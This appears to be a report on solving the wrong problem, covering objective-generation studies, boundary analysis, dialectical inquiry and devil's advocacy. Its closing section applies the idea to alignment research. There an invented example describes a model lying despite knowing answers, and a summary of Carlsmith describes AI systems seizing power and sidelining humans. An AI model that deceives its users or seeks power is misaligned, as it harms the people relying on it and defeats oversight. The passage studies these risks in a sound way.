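### What people leave off their own lists

The best evidence concerns objectives, which should be the easiest part of a formulation to get right because people are describing what they want. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested this on business students in three experiments. In the first, students imagined they were choosing a business school again and wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then read a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked any that matched one they had already written.

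In the second experiment, another group ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. In the third, students who were actually choosing a summer internship did no better, even though they had a week to think, a reminder during the week and encouragement to consult other people.

| | Business school | Business school, ranked a week later | Internship |
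|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Thought of unaided | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | Not ranked |

The internship students rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as the ones they had thought of, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9.

Ticking an objective is easier than thinking of one, so some students may have ticked too freely. To check that students were paying attention, the researchers added a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9. But that objective wasn't on the list students ticked, so its low score doesn't show how carefully they ticked. The counts also depend on how finely the researchers divided the list, which had separate entries for working at a respected company and for taking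 pride in a prestigious internship. On the other hand, students claimed matches generously. One matched "a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to meeting senior managers. The finding that people miss about half their objectives is therefore rough, and the importance ratings are better evidence that the omissions matter.

Bond and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions. A student who forgets that she wants to meet interesting people may still choose the same internship. Bond and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Paul Nutt, who found that organisations often judge strategic options by too few criteria and decide better when they use more. But organisations that consider more criteria may also have more time or better managers.

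Any such finding also depends on how the researcher judges whether a decision was good. If he counts a decision as a success when the organisation carries it out and sticks to it, the manager in the elevator story succeeds by buying the control system and keeping it, even if the tenants go on complaining. The researcher would notice when an organisation abandoned a solution, but would miss cases where it solved the wrong problem and was satisfied with the result.

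Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tested several ways of getting people to list more objectives. People listed more, with no loss of quality, when the researchers gave them the names of categories to think about, or warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Sample objectives helped less. The researchers concluded that people think neither broadly enough across the whole range of objectives nor deeply enough within the part they do consider.

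Even with prompting of this kind, one person's list can be incomplete. In 1995 Keeney began helping Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen acquired firms, to state its objectives. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about customers, shareholders and other categories, and sent each executive a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half. The group agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted, but agreement in a group that includes the chairman is weaker evidence than 12 separate answers.

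The published table of which executives named which objectives shows that asking a second and third person was much more worthwhile than asking a twelfth. Two executives chosen at random would have supplied about 23 of the 39 objectives between them, three would have supplied 28, and six would have supplied 35. The twelfth would have added a quarter of an objective on average.

### Boundary analysis

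Dunn's boundary analysis relies on this pattern to tell an analyst when to stop. Dunn, in *Public Policy Analysis*, his textbook, compares her to homesteaders who clear the land around their farm because enemies may be hiding in the wilderness. However much they clear, they never feel completely safe, and at some point they have to stop and look after the crops. The procedure has three steps:

1. Contact some of the people with a stake in the situation and ask each to name two others, the one who agrees with them most and the one who agrees least. Continue until nobody names anyone new. Statisticians call this a snowball sample.
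2. Collect each person's formulation of the problem, from interviews or from documents they have written.
3. Plot the people along the horizontal axis of a graph and the running total of new formulations on the vertical axis. When the curve goes flat, stop.

Dunn expects the curve to flatten after 15 to 25 people. Asking for an opponent is a good idea, because people who recommend only their allies will soon lead the analyst back to the same names. He goes too far in claiming that the sample has no sampling error because it includes everyone, since it includes only the people somebody thought to name. If tenants name other tenants and the manager names her staff, nobody may name the cleaner who uses the elevators every night. Dunn admits in a footnote that the sample could miss people, but considers this improbable.

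Dunn's main example is the American speed limit of 55 miles per hour. UIC Today's *Higher Speed Limits Cost Lives*, which covers the work of the public health researcher Lee Friedman, reports that the national limit began in 1974 in response to the previous year's oil embargo, and that road deaths fell by almost 17 per cent in its first year. States later disagreed sharply about whether it saved lives. Dunn analysed documents by 38 state officials responsible for reporting on the effects of the 55 limit and the later 65 limit. Pennsylvania and New Jersey were convinced that speed limits affected deaths, while Illinois, Washington and Idaho disagreed just as firmly.

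The officials used 718 hypotheses to defend or dispute the claim that the 55 mph limit saved lives. Dunn counted 109 of them as "unique" and found that the number of unique hypotheses levelled off after the 22nd official. Several concerned the economy, including unemployment, industrial production and the price of oil. A regression using the variables he had found explained over 80 per cent of the variance in road deaths, while the speed limit explained about 15 per cent. He concluded that the limit was relatively ineffective in saving lives.

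### Distinct, or named only once?

Dunn writes that the 109 unique hypotheses "did not duplicate hypotheses advanced by any other stakeholder." The 109 could be all the distinct hypotheses, or only those that a single stakeholder advanced. Suppose three tenants explain what is wrong with the elevators. The first says that the wait is long and the lobby crowded, the second says that the wait is long and boring, and the third repeats the first. Of their six suggestions, three are distinct (long, crowded and boring). Only "boring" fits Dunn's wording, because only one tenant mentioned it.

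If each of the 109 was named by only one official, the list is far from complete. If someone shuffled the 718 hypotheses and read them one by one, the last would be new only if no other official had named it, and the chance of that is 109/718, or 15 per cent. The next hypothesis from a similar official would have about the same chance of being new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this way of estimating how much a sample has missed. Since the officials named 19 hypotheses each on average, a 39th official would add about three new ones.

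If 109 is instead the number of distinct hypotheses, the list looks much more complete. A flat curve then means that the last 16 officials named about 300 hypotheses without adding a new one. If each had even a 1 per cent chance of being new, a run that long would happen only about one time in twenty.

Dunn probably meant distinct hypotheses. On the other reading, the curve could be flat only if the last 16 officials had no ideas of their own, which is hard to believe given how sharply they disagreed. However, Dunn calls his graph a Pareto chart, and such charts usually put the largest contributions first. If he sorted the officials by how many new hypotheses they contributed, the curve would flatten no matter what they had written.

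An analyst can avoid both difficulties by interviewing people in random order and counting the formulations that only one person named. Dividing that count by the number of people interviewed gives roughly how many new formulations to expect from the next interview, which she can weigh against its cost. At Seagate, three objectives each came from only one of the twelve executives, so a thirteenth interview could be expected to add a quarter of an objective (3/12).

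She still has to decide which formulations count as the same. If she groups "unemployment" and "falling industrial production" under "the economy", her list will be shorter and her curve will flatten sooner, though she has learned nothing more. Having a second person sort the same documents would show how much the result depends on her categories.

### Who gets asked

A flat curve can show that people like those in the sample have little to add. It can't show that nobody else does.

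The nine-dot puzzle, which Dunn's textbook uses for another purpose, is a good illustration. The solver has to join nine dots, arranged in three rows of three, with four connected straight lines. Most people fail because they assume the lines must stay inside the square formed by the dots, which the instructions don't require. If an analyst asked fifty people how they understood the puzzle, her curve would probably flatten early, and the right formulation might well be missing.

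She can also miss a rare view by chance. If one person in twenty would mention boredom, the chance that none of 22 people will is 0.95²², or 32 per cent. She would have to ask 59 people to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The rare formulation may be the one she needs, as in the elevator story, where one assistant thought of the mirrors. Dunn argues that rarely mentioned hypotheses are more informative than common ones, because common ones don't challenge what people already believe. That is a reason to distrust a sample that is likely to miss them.

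The 38 officials disagreed with one another, but they all had the same kind of job and were all answering the same question, whether the 55 mph limit saved lives. The limit had begun as a response to an oil shortage. Someone who judges it by the fuel it saves, or by the hours drivers lose, has a different goal and a different test of success, so her formulation won't appear on any list of hypotheses about road deaths. Dunn collected a wide range of causes, but causes are only one part of a formulation.

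Causes can still be worth collecting. In another of the textbook's examples, reformers blamed overcrowded jails on the number of people held before trial and wanted to release more of them. They overlooked plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a reduced or dropped charge. If defendants who are free until their trial agree to fewer bargains, there will be more trials and longer delays. Those still in jail will then wait longer, and the jail population may rise. A prosecutor or defence lawyer would be more likely to think of this than another reformer.

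*Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* recommends choosing people because they will see the situation differently. For a hotel with slow elevators, it suggests gathering 15 to 20 people, including engineers, psychologists, interior decorators and guests, and having each type define the problem in its own group before the groups debate their definitions. This procedure has no rule for telling whether the list of definitions is complete, but it is more likely to identify the guests' boredom as the problem than interviewing engineers until they repeat themselves. It also brings in the people whose cooperation a solution will need. The article concedes that the procedure would be a waste of time for simple problems with minor consequences.

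### What the speed limit did

Dunn's conclusion about the speed limit does not follow from his regression. The share of the variance that a cause explains depends on how much the cause itself varies, as well as on the size of its effect. Suppose that annual road deaths have a standard deviation of 4,000, and that a speed limit is in force in half of the years and is unrelated to the other causes (the figures are invented). If it explains 15 per cent of the variance, its effect on the annual total is

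2 × √0.15 × 4,000 ≈ 3,100 deaths

Few people would call a law that prevents 3,100 deaths a year ineffective. If the same limit had been in force every year, it would have explained none of the variance, however many lives it saved. Rose made the same point about causes of disease that everyone is exposed to.

Researchers who studied changes in speed limits directly found that higher limits were associated with more deaths. *Effects of the 65 MPH Speed Limit on Injury Morbidity and Mortality* compared roads where the limit had risen to 65 mph with roads where it had not changed, using data from 1978 to 1988. After adjusting for long-term trends, seasons and other known influences on crashes, it found 19.2 per cent more deaths on the roads with the higher limit.

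Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995 and left the states to set their own. Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009), in *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit*, examined the following ten years and attributed a 3.2 per cent increase in road deaths to higher limits. The increase covers all types of road and amounts to 12,545 deaths.

*The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019) is especially relevant to Dunn's argument because its model includes unemployment, one of Dunn's rival causes. The model also includes seat belt use and the proportion of the driving-age population who are young. Using state data from 1993 to 2017, Farmer found that raising the maximum speed limit by 5 miles per hour was associated with an 8.5 per cent higher death rate per mile travelled on interstates and freeways.

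None of these studies assigned speed limits at random, and the effect of raising a limit in the 1990s may differ from the effect of lowering it in 1974. The 17 per cent fall in the first year is particularly hard to interpret, because the oil shortage also gave people reason to drive less. But the three studies covered different periods and used different methods, and their results are hard to reconcile with Dunn's claim that the limit did little to save lives.

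Dunn's regression examines what makes road deaths rise and fall. A legislator voting on the speed limit needs to know how many more people will die if she raises it. The economy may best explain the changes in road deaths, but that doesn't help her, since nobody would increase unemployment to make the roads safer. In his textbook, Dunn distinguishes plausible causes from actionable ones, which policymakers can manipulate. Because he doesn't apply the distinction here, his main example of how to prevent a wrong-problem error contains such an error.

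The mistake came after the boundary analysis, when he chose what to calculate from the hypotheses he had collected. The list was useful because an analyst who wants to isolate the effect of a speed limit has to adjust for other things that affect deaths, and officials who dispute the limit's benefits are a good source of suggestions. Farmer adjusts for unemployment for this reason.

### Soft systems methodology

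Boundary analysis uses formulations as people state them. In soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland and colleagues at Lancaster University developed from the late 1960s, participants write them in a standard form that makes them easier to compare. They usually begin by drawing the situation, including its conflicts. They then write several "root definitions", each describing what a system does, how, and for what purpose.

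The elevator engineers might define a system that gets people to their floors faster, by adding capacity, in order to save time. The young assistant might define one that occupies people while they wait, by giving them something to look at, in order to end the complaints. For each definition, participants ask:

- who benefits or suffers
- who does the work
- what the system changes, and into what
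- what view of the world makes that change worth having
- who could stop it
- what constraints it has to accept

Some of these questions would have helped the manager. Asking who could stop staggered starting hours would have made her realise that she needed the agreement of the firms in the building, and asking who benefits from the mirrors might have reminded her of the employee who is still late for meetings.

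Participants next work out what activities each system would need, compare these with what actually happens, and look for changes that people with different views could all accept. They don't have to agree on a single definition, which helps when people want different things but also means that a group can finish the exercise without deciding whose problem to solve. The questions also don't supply a formulation that nobody in the group has thought of.

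### Testing the methods

Dunn admits that little research has examined whether methods for structuring problems work, and that the results so far are inconclusive or conflicting. He mentions some progress in intelligence analysis, where researchers have begun to combine findings from separate studies. Practitioners have not always looked for evidence either. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, published in 1979, cites an estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of programmes to improve organisations included any evaluation.

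One of Dunn's explanations is that American journals are reluctant to publish work on the subject. In 2009, 45 academics from 11 countries signed a letter to *ORMS Today*, an operations research magazine, pointing out that their American colleagues had virtually ignored these methods. A more basic difficulty, which Dunn also describes, is that researchers have no clear standard for judging how well someone has structured a problem. They can count formulations, as Bond and colleagues counted objectives, and ask judges to rate their quality. But a longer list of good objectives is useful only if it leads to a better decision, and researchers still have to show that it does.

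Researchers could test this more directly with cases where the mistake is already known. For example, they could give teams the facts of Kimball's neutron experiment as the statistician first received them. Half the teams would use a structuring method, and the other half would work however they liked for the same amount of time. The researchers would then count how many teams in each half asked about the "corrected" doses. This test would be less useful for the Florida canals, where residents disagree about what a solution should achieve, so there would be no agreed answer to score against.

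## Arguing opposed formulations against each other

An analyst who has collected several formulations of a problem still has to choose one, and the people who supplied them may not have noticed the assumptions in each one. Management scholars have proposed several ways of having someone argue against a formulation before anyone acts on it. One is dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason designed for company planning. *Dialectical Decision Theory* recommended it a few years later for reducing wrong-problem errors.

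### Two ways to attack a plan

In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), Mason wanted a planning technique to do two things. It should expose the assumptions under a plan so that managers can reconsider them, and it should suggest new and more relevant assumptions. He thought that existing techniques often failed to do this. Dialectical inquiry works roughly as follows:

1. One group studies the data, recommends a plan and writes down the assumptions behind it.
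2. A second group reverses the main assumptions and builds a rival plan from the same data.
3. The two groups debate in front of the people who will decide.
4. The decision makers choose the assumptions they now believe and base a final plan on them.

Suppose the building manager's records show that most complaints arrive between 8.45 and 9.15. The engineers take this as evidence that the elevators lack capacity, since waits are longest then. Their opponents reply that this is also when people spend longest in the lobby with nothing to do. The manager learns from the debate that her records fit both plans, which she might have missed if she had heard only from the engineers.

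A devil's advocate has the smaller job of attacking the assumptions and reasoning behind a group's plan, without having to offer an alternative. The group revises and resubmits the plan until the advocate has no serious objections left or the group gives up, so the process produces either a stronger version of the original plan or no plan. An advocate could show that nobody will notice a wait three seconds shorter, but the manager would still have to think of the mirrors herself. By Mason's standards, devil's advocacy exposes assumptions but doesn't necessarily suggest better ones.

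It does spare people from arguing for something absurd. Dialectical inquiry requires a rival plan that contradicts the original, even if nobody believes in it. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) doubted that people inside a company would be willing to argue for a plan that completely contradicted a colleague's.

### Rating the assumptions

Mason, Mitroff and James Emshoff later developed strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST), which focuses on the assumptions instead of the plans. Mitroff and Emshoff (1979), in *On Strategic Assumption-Making*, argued that any method for ill-structured problems must expose assumptions and then challenge them. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* describes a five-phase procedure that the manager could use to decide whether to buy the control system.

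She first forms groups of six to eight people, or fewer for a decision this small. Members of a group should get on well, but the groups should differ as much as possible in what they know and how they see the problem. She puts the engineers in a group that starts from the control system, and the young assistant and the receptionist in a group that starts from the mirrors.

Each group then meets separately and lists its assumptions. Kilmann's *Assumptional Analysis*, which explains a closely related method, suggests asking what would have to be true of each stakeholder for the plan to be right. The groups should include even assumptions that look ridiculous, because they will judge the list later.

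In the third phase, each group asks of every assumption whether it would matter if the opposite were true. The engineers had assumed that the supplier would send the same technician on every visit. They cross that out, since a different technician would do just as well. They rate what remains for importance and certainty. These are some of the two groups' ratings (all invented):

| Assumption | Group | Importance (out of 10) | Chance that it is true | What to do with it |
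|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner will pay for the system | Control system | 9 | 95% | Rely on it |
| Tenants will notice a wait three seconds shorter | Control system | 8 | 50% | Investigate |
| Tenants will stay if the wait is shorter | Control system | 10 | 60% | Investigate |
| Every firm will go on starting work at nine | Control system | 7 | 0% | Rewrite |
| Tenants are bored while they wait | Mirrors | 9 | 60% | Investigate |
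| Tenants will stay if the wait is less dull | Mirrors | 10 | 60% | Investigate |
| The cleaners have time to polish the mirrors | Mirrors | 2 | 70% | Set aside |

The zero is there because the receptionist knows that one firm is moving its start to ten o'clock next month. The Institute for Manufacturing wants strategic premises to be as certainly true as possible. Kilmann also looks for assumptions that are important and certainly false, since people may have been acting on them for years.

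If a group needs a more precise scale, the Institute for Manufacturing suggests that each member compare the assumptions in pairs. Suppose a member considers assumption A three times as important as B and six times as important as C, and B twice as important as C. Her weights are then in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or 67, 22 and 11 per cent. The group combines its members' weights and can discuss why they differ.

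The two groups meet in the fourth phase. A speaker for each presents its ratings, and at first the other group may ask only for clarification. Then everyone debates the combined list of assumptions. They keep the ones they agree on and try to reword the rest until both groups can accept them. Here they agree that the owner has the money and that starting times can change, but they disagree about why the tenants are complaining.

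In the last phase, the participants try to settle the remaining disagreements, and anything they can't settle becomes an issue to investigate. They write a planning book that lists the most critical issues, what is known about each, and what information someone will collect. The top entry in the manager's book is whether the tenants will stay if the elevators stop annoying them. Nobody has asked them, so she telephones the ten who are threatening to leave.

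Six tell her they would stay if the lobby were less boring, and one says he keeps arriving late for meetings. The other three have been offered cheaper offices across the street and would leave no matter how good the elevators were. After a final debate, she puts up mirrors, asks the employer of the man who arrives late to consider a later start, and starts negotiating rent with the other three.

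Neither group had thought of rent. They discovered it because both had written down the assumption that the tenants would stay if the wait improved, and such an assumption can prove false for reasons that nobody in either group imagined. An analyst who instead checks formulations by comparing them with one another can find that A is better than B, but can't easily find that both are wrong.

The procedure also has a weakness here. If both groups had been 95 per cent sure that the tenants would stay, they would have relied on that assumption and never made the calls. People are less likely to investigate a false assumption the more confidently they all share it.

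Something like this may have happened in a workshop that Kilmann describes. Over nine hours, he had twenty professionals in organisational change work in groups of specialists in human resources, organisational development and organisational design. Each group had to argue that its speciality offered companies the best way to improve. The groups' lists of stakeholders overlapped by about 95 per cent, but their concerns differed so much that each group had dismissed or overlooked what worried the other two. Six representatives then compared the groups' assumptions and found that each group had assumed the work of the other two specialities was already done. They concluded that companies need all three.

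That discovery was useful, and the specialists probably wouldn't have made it separately. But Kilmann had not asked any group to argue that a company might need none of them. He was convinced that the day changed how the participants thought, but acknowledged that he had no scientific results to support this.

### The first experiments

*An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (1978), by Richard Cosier and two colleagues, observed that the few early field studies of dialectical inquiry had reported generally favourable reactions from people who had tried it, but had not shown that it produced better plans. Cosier and his colleagues therefore turned to a controlled study.

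Much of the early research on the two methods used a prediction task, as Schweiger and a colleague noted in 1984. In a task of this type, a participant sees several clues, predicts a number from them, learns the correct number and tries again. Suppose she has to predict a company's sales from its orders and its advertising. An expert advises her to give orders 80 per cent of the weight and advertising 20 per cent. If orders stand at 10 and advertising at 40, he would predict

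0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16

A devil's advocate gives the participant reasons to doubt the expert's weights. In dialectical inquiry, an opponent reverses the weights and predicts 34. If the experimenter has secretly given the clues equal weight, the answer is 25, so the expert's and the opponent's predictions are both off by 9. The test is convenient because the experimenter can measure the participant's error exactly, but he has already decided which quantity she should predict and which clues she may use.

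Cosier thought the experimental evidence was unfavourable to dialectical inquiry. His *Further Thoughts on Dialectical Inquiry* (1981), a reply to Mitroff and Mason, reports their objections that policy and planning largely cannot be studied through conventional experiments and that the experimenters had not set up the dialectical method properly. Cosier maintained that the field needed controlled experiments and that its members should accept unwelcome results.

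Both sides had a point. Weighing two clues is a poor substitute for working out what a company's problem is. Schweiger and his colleague also raised serious questions about how earlier researchers had set up the two methods, including whether the order in which participants received the material affected the results. But Mitroff and Mason needed to say what result would count against their position. Mitroff and Bonoma had used Duhem's argument to show that a researcher can always blame a failed prediction on a background assumption, and one such assumption is that the experimenter carried out the method correctly.

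### Better plans, less happy groups

In the best-known comparison, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave groups a task closer to a real decision. Each group analysed a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, in which members discuss the case until they agree. Judges then rated the groups' assumptions and recommendations.

Chanin and Simko repeated the design with a computerised business game instead of a case. They used sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers, divided equally among the three methods and a control condition. They measured how much each group invested in plant and in research and development, reasoning that groups that examined their assumptions would plan further ahead.

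| | Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | Chanin and Simko |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of assumptions | Dialectical inquiry best, consensus worst | Not measured |
| Quality of recommendations | Both conflict methods better than consensus | Not measured |
| Long-term investment | Not measured | Dialectical inquiry highest |
| Members' satisfaction | Consensus highest | Dialectical inquiry highest |

The 1986 groups that decided by consensus were also keener to keep working together and more willing to accept the decision. This matters when a manager's staff have to carry out the plan, because a slightly worse plan that they support may do more good than a better one that half of them resent.

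The satisfaction results contradict each other, and Chanin and Simko's experiment is too small to overturn the earlier one. It had only two groups of managers for each method. Even if the method made no difference, both dialectical inquiry groups would invest more than both consensus groups one time in six. The comparison among students is stronger, because four groups would all invest more than another four by chance only one time in seventy. Chanin and Simko reported that participants found the debates exhilarating, but debate may be less exhilarating in a meeting where someone's budget is at stake than in a game.

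High investment is also a doubtful measure of a good decision, because a company can invest too much. In *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, Simko (1992) also measured performance, using undergraduates, graduate students and managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry did better than groups using consensus. So did groups using dialectical exchange, Simko's own variation, in which two subgroups write plans and then each argues for the other's. Dialectical exchange performed about as well as ordinary dialectical inquiry, with significantly less perceived conflict. The method is attractive because people have to understand a rival's plan to defend it, but this evidence comes from the person who invented it.

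*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, summarises more than twenty years of research as showing that both methods improve group performance compared with following an expert without organised conflict. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis had found this advantage for devil's advocacy. However, following an unquestioned expert is a low standard for comparison, and most managers would at least discuss the plan, so comparing the methods with consensus is a more demanding test.

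The choice between the two conflict methods is less clear. A manager who mainly wants better assumptions has some reason to prefer dialectical inquiry. If she already has a plan and an afternoon to examine it, devil's advocacy will probably give her most of the benefit for less work.

### Real and assigned opponents

In both methods, people may be arguing for positions they don't hold. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested whether that matters by putting 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members favoured the same option from the start, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from choosing to read mostly information that supported the option they already favoured.

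An assigned critic can still be better than none. Roberto (2012) and two colleagues gave groups a mystery devised by the psychologist Garold Stasser. They asked one member of some groups to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently. Those groups did much better than the control groups. The researchers didn't observe what these members did, so the improvement may have come more from the encouragement than from the questioning.

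A manager would do better to invite the employee who keeps arriving late to the debate than to ask a colleague to imagine his objections. The employee will raise points that the colleague wouldn't think of, and he is less likely to stop arguing when the meeting runs over. Collecting formulations before organising a debate helps to find such opponents, because participants in Dunn's boundary analysis are asked to name someone who disagrees.

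### A problem chosen by the experimenter

In all of these experiments, someone had defined the problem before the participants arrived. The person predicting sales couldn't object that sales were the wrong thing to predict. A team in the business game could change its investment but not the company's goal. The group working on the mystery had to find a solution that was already fixed.

The 1986 experiment gave the groups more freedom, because they had to work out their own assumptions and recommendations. But a group can lose marks for rejecting the question. Suppose an experimenter writes a case about the elevators, asks groups to choose among three control systems, and gives the judges a list of each system's strengths and weaknesses. A group that recommends mirrors may get a low score, even though it was the only one to notice what was wrong with the question.

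The experiments therefore provide evidence mainly about the parts of a formulation that participants could change, usually the causes and the options. They provide very little about the goal or the test of success, because the experimenter supplied both. The experiments are still useful, because people often formulate the wrong problem after making a false assumption about a cause, and better assumptions should prevent some of those errors.

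In Kimball's neutron case, a statistician who listed what his comparison required would have had to write something like "all the mutations in the cyclotron experiment were caused by neutrons". He knew, or could easily have learned, that 7 per cent of the dose was gamma rays. The assumption was important and certainly false, so no debate would have been necessary. A devil's advocate might have found the error by asking about the "corrected" doses. Dialectical inquiry seems less suitable, because the geneticist and the statistician had no opposed positions to debate.

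The experiments also don't measure how often the methods raise false alarms. An energetic critic can persuade a group to abandon a good formulation as well as a bad one. Judges who rate only the final plan will notice if it gets worse, but they can't separate that damage from the errors the critic prevented.

The methods also take a lot of time. Smith's *The Robotics Decision* provides a SAST training exercise for four subgroups of three to seven people. It takes about three and a half hours, or 42 to 98 person-hours in total. Everyone receives a written case history for this practice problem. A real decision would take more time, because somebody would also have to collect the information that the planning book asks for.

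### Devil's advocates in intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies are among the few organisations that have adopted such methods as policy. A 2004 US law requires analysts to use structured techniques. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) evaluated twelve of these techniques, including devil's advocacy, and asked 80 analysts at one agency whether they used them.

One analyst in three reported never using any of the techniques. Analysts with training were more likely to use them, and those who considered them valuable were also more likely to, though the effect was smaller. Coulthart found no significant relation between time pressure and use. If he is right, an agency that wants more structured analysis should train its staff before it extends their deadlines.

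He reviewed a large random sample of research and concluded that three of the twelve techniques had moderate to strong evidence behind them: devil's advocacy, brainstorming, and the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and test each against the evidence. He also found that conflict tends to improve analysis, that working face to face makes people less creative, and that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. His own experiment, with 21 graduate students, supported the findings about creativity and weighing evidence. He didn't report that it confirmed the finding about conflict, so the case for devil's advocacy depends on the review.

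*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) called for more comprehensive reviews and for interviews with analysts, their managers and the people who read their work. The readers are especially worth asking about wrong-problem errors. An analyst can judge whether a report is well argued, but the official who received it is better placed to know whether it addressed the question she needed answered.

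Dutch military intelligence has a permanent devil's advocate. Claver, in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, credits the role with preventing complacency and giving decision makers more confidence in the service's reports. He warns that the advocate will need more technical knowledge to examine analyses that depend on complex data systems. His account is favourable and covers only one service, and greater confidence helps only if the reports deserve it. Still, a critic with a permanent post has less to fear from colleagues than one appointed by the group for a single discussion.

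### A protocol for strategic problems

All of these methods began as ways to improve plans or analyses. In *A Protocol Mechanism for Solving the "Right" Strategic Problem*, Cummings and Nickerson (2024) instead start from the Type III error, in the sense of solving the wrong problem. They consider it common and costly in organisations, and complain that little research offers a way to reduce it based on a theory of its causes.

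Baer, Dirks and Nickerson had earlier addressed part of this question in *Microfoundations of strategic problem formulation*, which is about teams whose members differ from one another. They predicted what would make such teams formulate complex problems too narrowly, and proposed a structured process designed to overcome each obstacle. Cummings and Nickerson apply the same approach to obstacles within a single person's thinking.

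They draw on dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, intuitive judgments from slower, deliberate reasoning. On these theories, a manager is most at risk of error when a problem looks familiar. A formulation comes to mind at once and feels right, so she sees little reason to question it. The elevator manager, for example, heard "slow elevators" and telephoned the elevator engineers.

Cummings and Nickerson use theories of this kind to derive hypotheses about when Type III errors are likely in strategic decisions. They turn the hypotheses into three criteria for a protocol, design one that meets them, and use a case study to explain how to apply it. The order is sensible because a critic can check whether each step follows from the last. If the hypotheses about intuition are wrong, for instance, a protocol could meet all three criteria and still do nothing to prevent errors.

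The case study can show that people are able to follow the protocol, and perhaps that they changed their minds while doing so, but not how often they would have solved the wrong problem without it. If managers solved the wrong problem in 30 per cent of strategic decisions without the protocol and 15 per cent with it (both figures are invented), a researcher would need about 120 decisions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

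A sharper test than counting errors would compare the protocol's effect across situations. If the protocol works for the reasons Cummings and Nickerson give, it should help most where they expect errors and make little difference elsewhere. A protocol that helped equally everywhere might be working only because it makes people spend longer on the problem. For either test, someone would have to decide which of the 240 decisions had addressed the wrong problem, preferably without knowing which managers had used the protocol.

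## Whether alignment research is solving the wrong problem

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than today's. Some researchers train and test existing models, while others work on theory for systems that don't exist yet. Their topics include transparency (working out what is going on inside a model) and oversight (supervising a model on tasks that people find hard to check).

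Several critics think much of this work addresses the wrong problem. None of the critics below calls this a Type III error, so the comparison with Kimball's and Mitroff's cases is this report's. But anyone who makes this criticism has to say what the right problem is and where the researchers lost sight of it.

### From the aim to the claim

A researcher starts with an aim, turns it into a research question and then into a task she can carry out, and finally makes a claim about the result. A wrong-problem error can enter at any of these steps.

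Suppose a researcher wants to prevent future AI systems from deceiving people (the example and its figures are invented). She asks whether a new training method makes a model more honest. To find out, she puts 1,000 factual questions to the model before and after the training and counts the false answers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 150 | 30 |
| Lies, where the model had the right answer | 50 | 50 |
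| All false answers | 200 | 80 |

She sees only the bottom row, and reports that the method cuts dishonesty by 60 per cent. Her count is right, and she would get about the same result from 100,000 questions. But the training has taught the model more facts without making it more honest. She went wrong when she turned her question into a task, as the designers of the hospital software did by predicting costs instead of need.

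Even if she finds a way to count only the lies, she may still be asking the wrong question. Future systems may deceive people for reasons that today's models don't have, and a method that works on today's lies may not work on theirs. Her aim could also be wrong. If the main danger is that a few people will use honest AI systems to seize power, she has spent her time on a lesser problem.

A mistake in the claim is the easiest to correct. She could report that the method reduces false answers to factual questions, which is true. That would mislead nobody, but she would be no closer to preventing deception.

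### Several aims with one name

*The problem with the word 'alignment'* argues that there is no single alignment problem and that the phrase conflates several technical and social problems. These include preventing AI agents from taking over, making their reasoning intelligible to people, getting them to solve problems as specified, and ensuring that they don't erode human agency. A researcher could succeed at one of these and make no progress on the others.

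Even people who worry mainly about takeover disagree about what would count as success. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, gives the most careful definitions. Carlsmith starts from two goals. The first is safety, which means avoiding a loss of control in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, until they are the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, by which he means AI far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task.

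Anyone who fails on Safety has failed on the alignment problem. For everyone else, Carlsmith distinguishes three outcomes:

| | Do superintelligent AI agents exist? | Can people safely draw on their main useful abilities? | Do people have access to the main benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the problem | No | Not applicable | Perhaps, by other means |
| Handled the problem | Yes | No | Perhaps, by other means |
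| Solved the problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The other means include narrower AI systems and enhanced human minds. Carlsmith considered the world of early 2025 to be avoiding the problem, but without getting the benefits. He would accept giving up some benefits if safety required it, but his essays focus on solving the problem because he thought people might build superintelligent agents quite soon.

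His definition of solving is weaker than several that other people have in mind:

| Stricter standard | What it requires | Why Carlsmith doesn't require it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People can safely build even the most powerful AI agents possible | The first superintelligent systems can help with later ones |
| Fully competitive safety | They can do so while keeping up with the most reckless developers | Safety only has to be cheap enough for the competition that actually exists |
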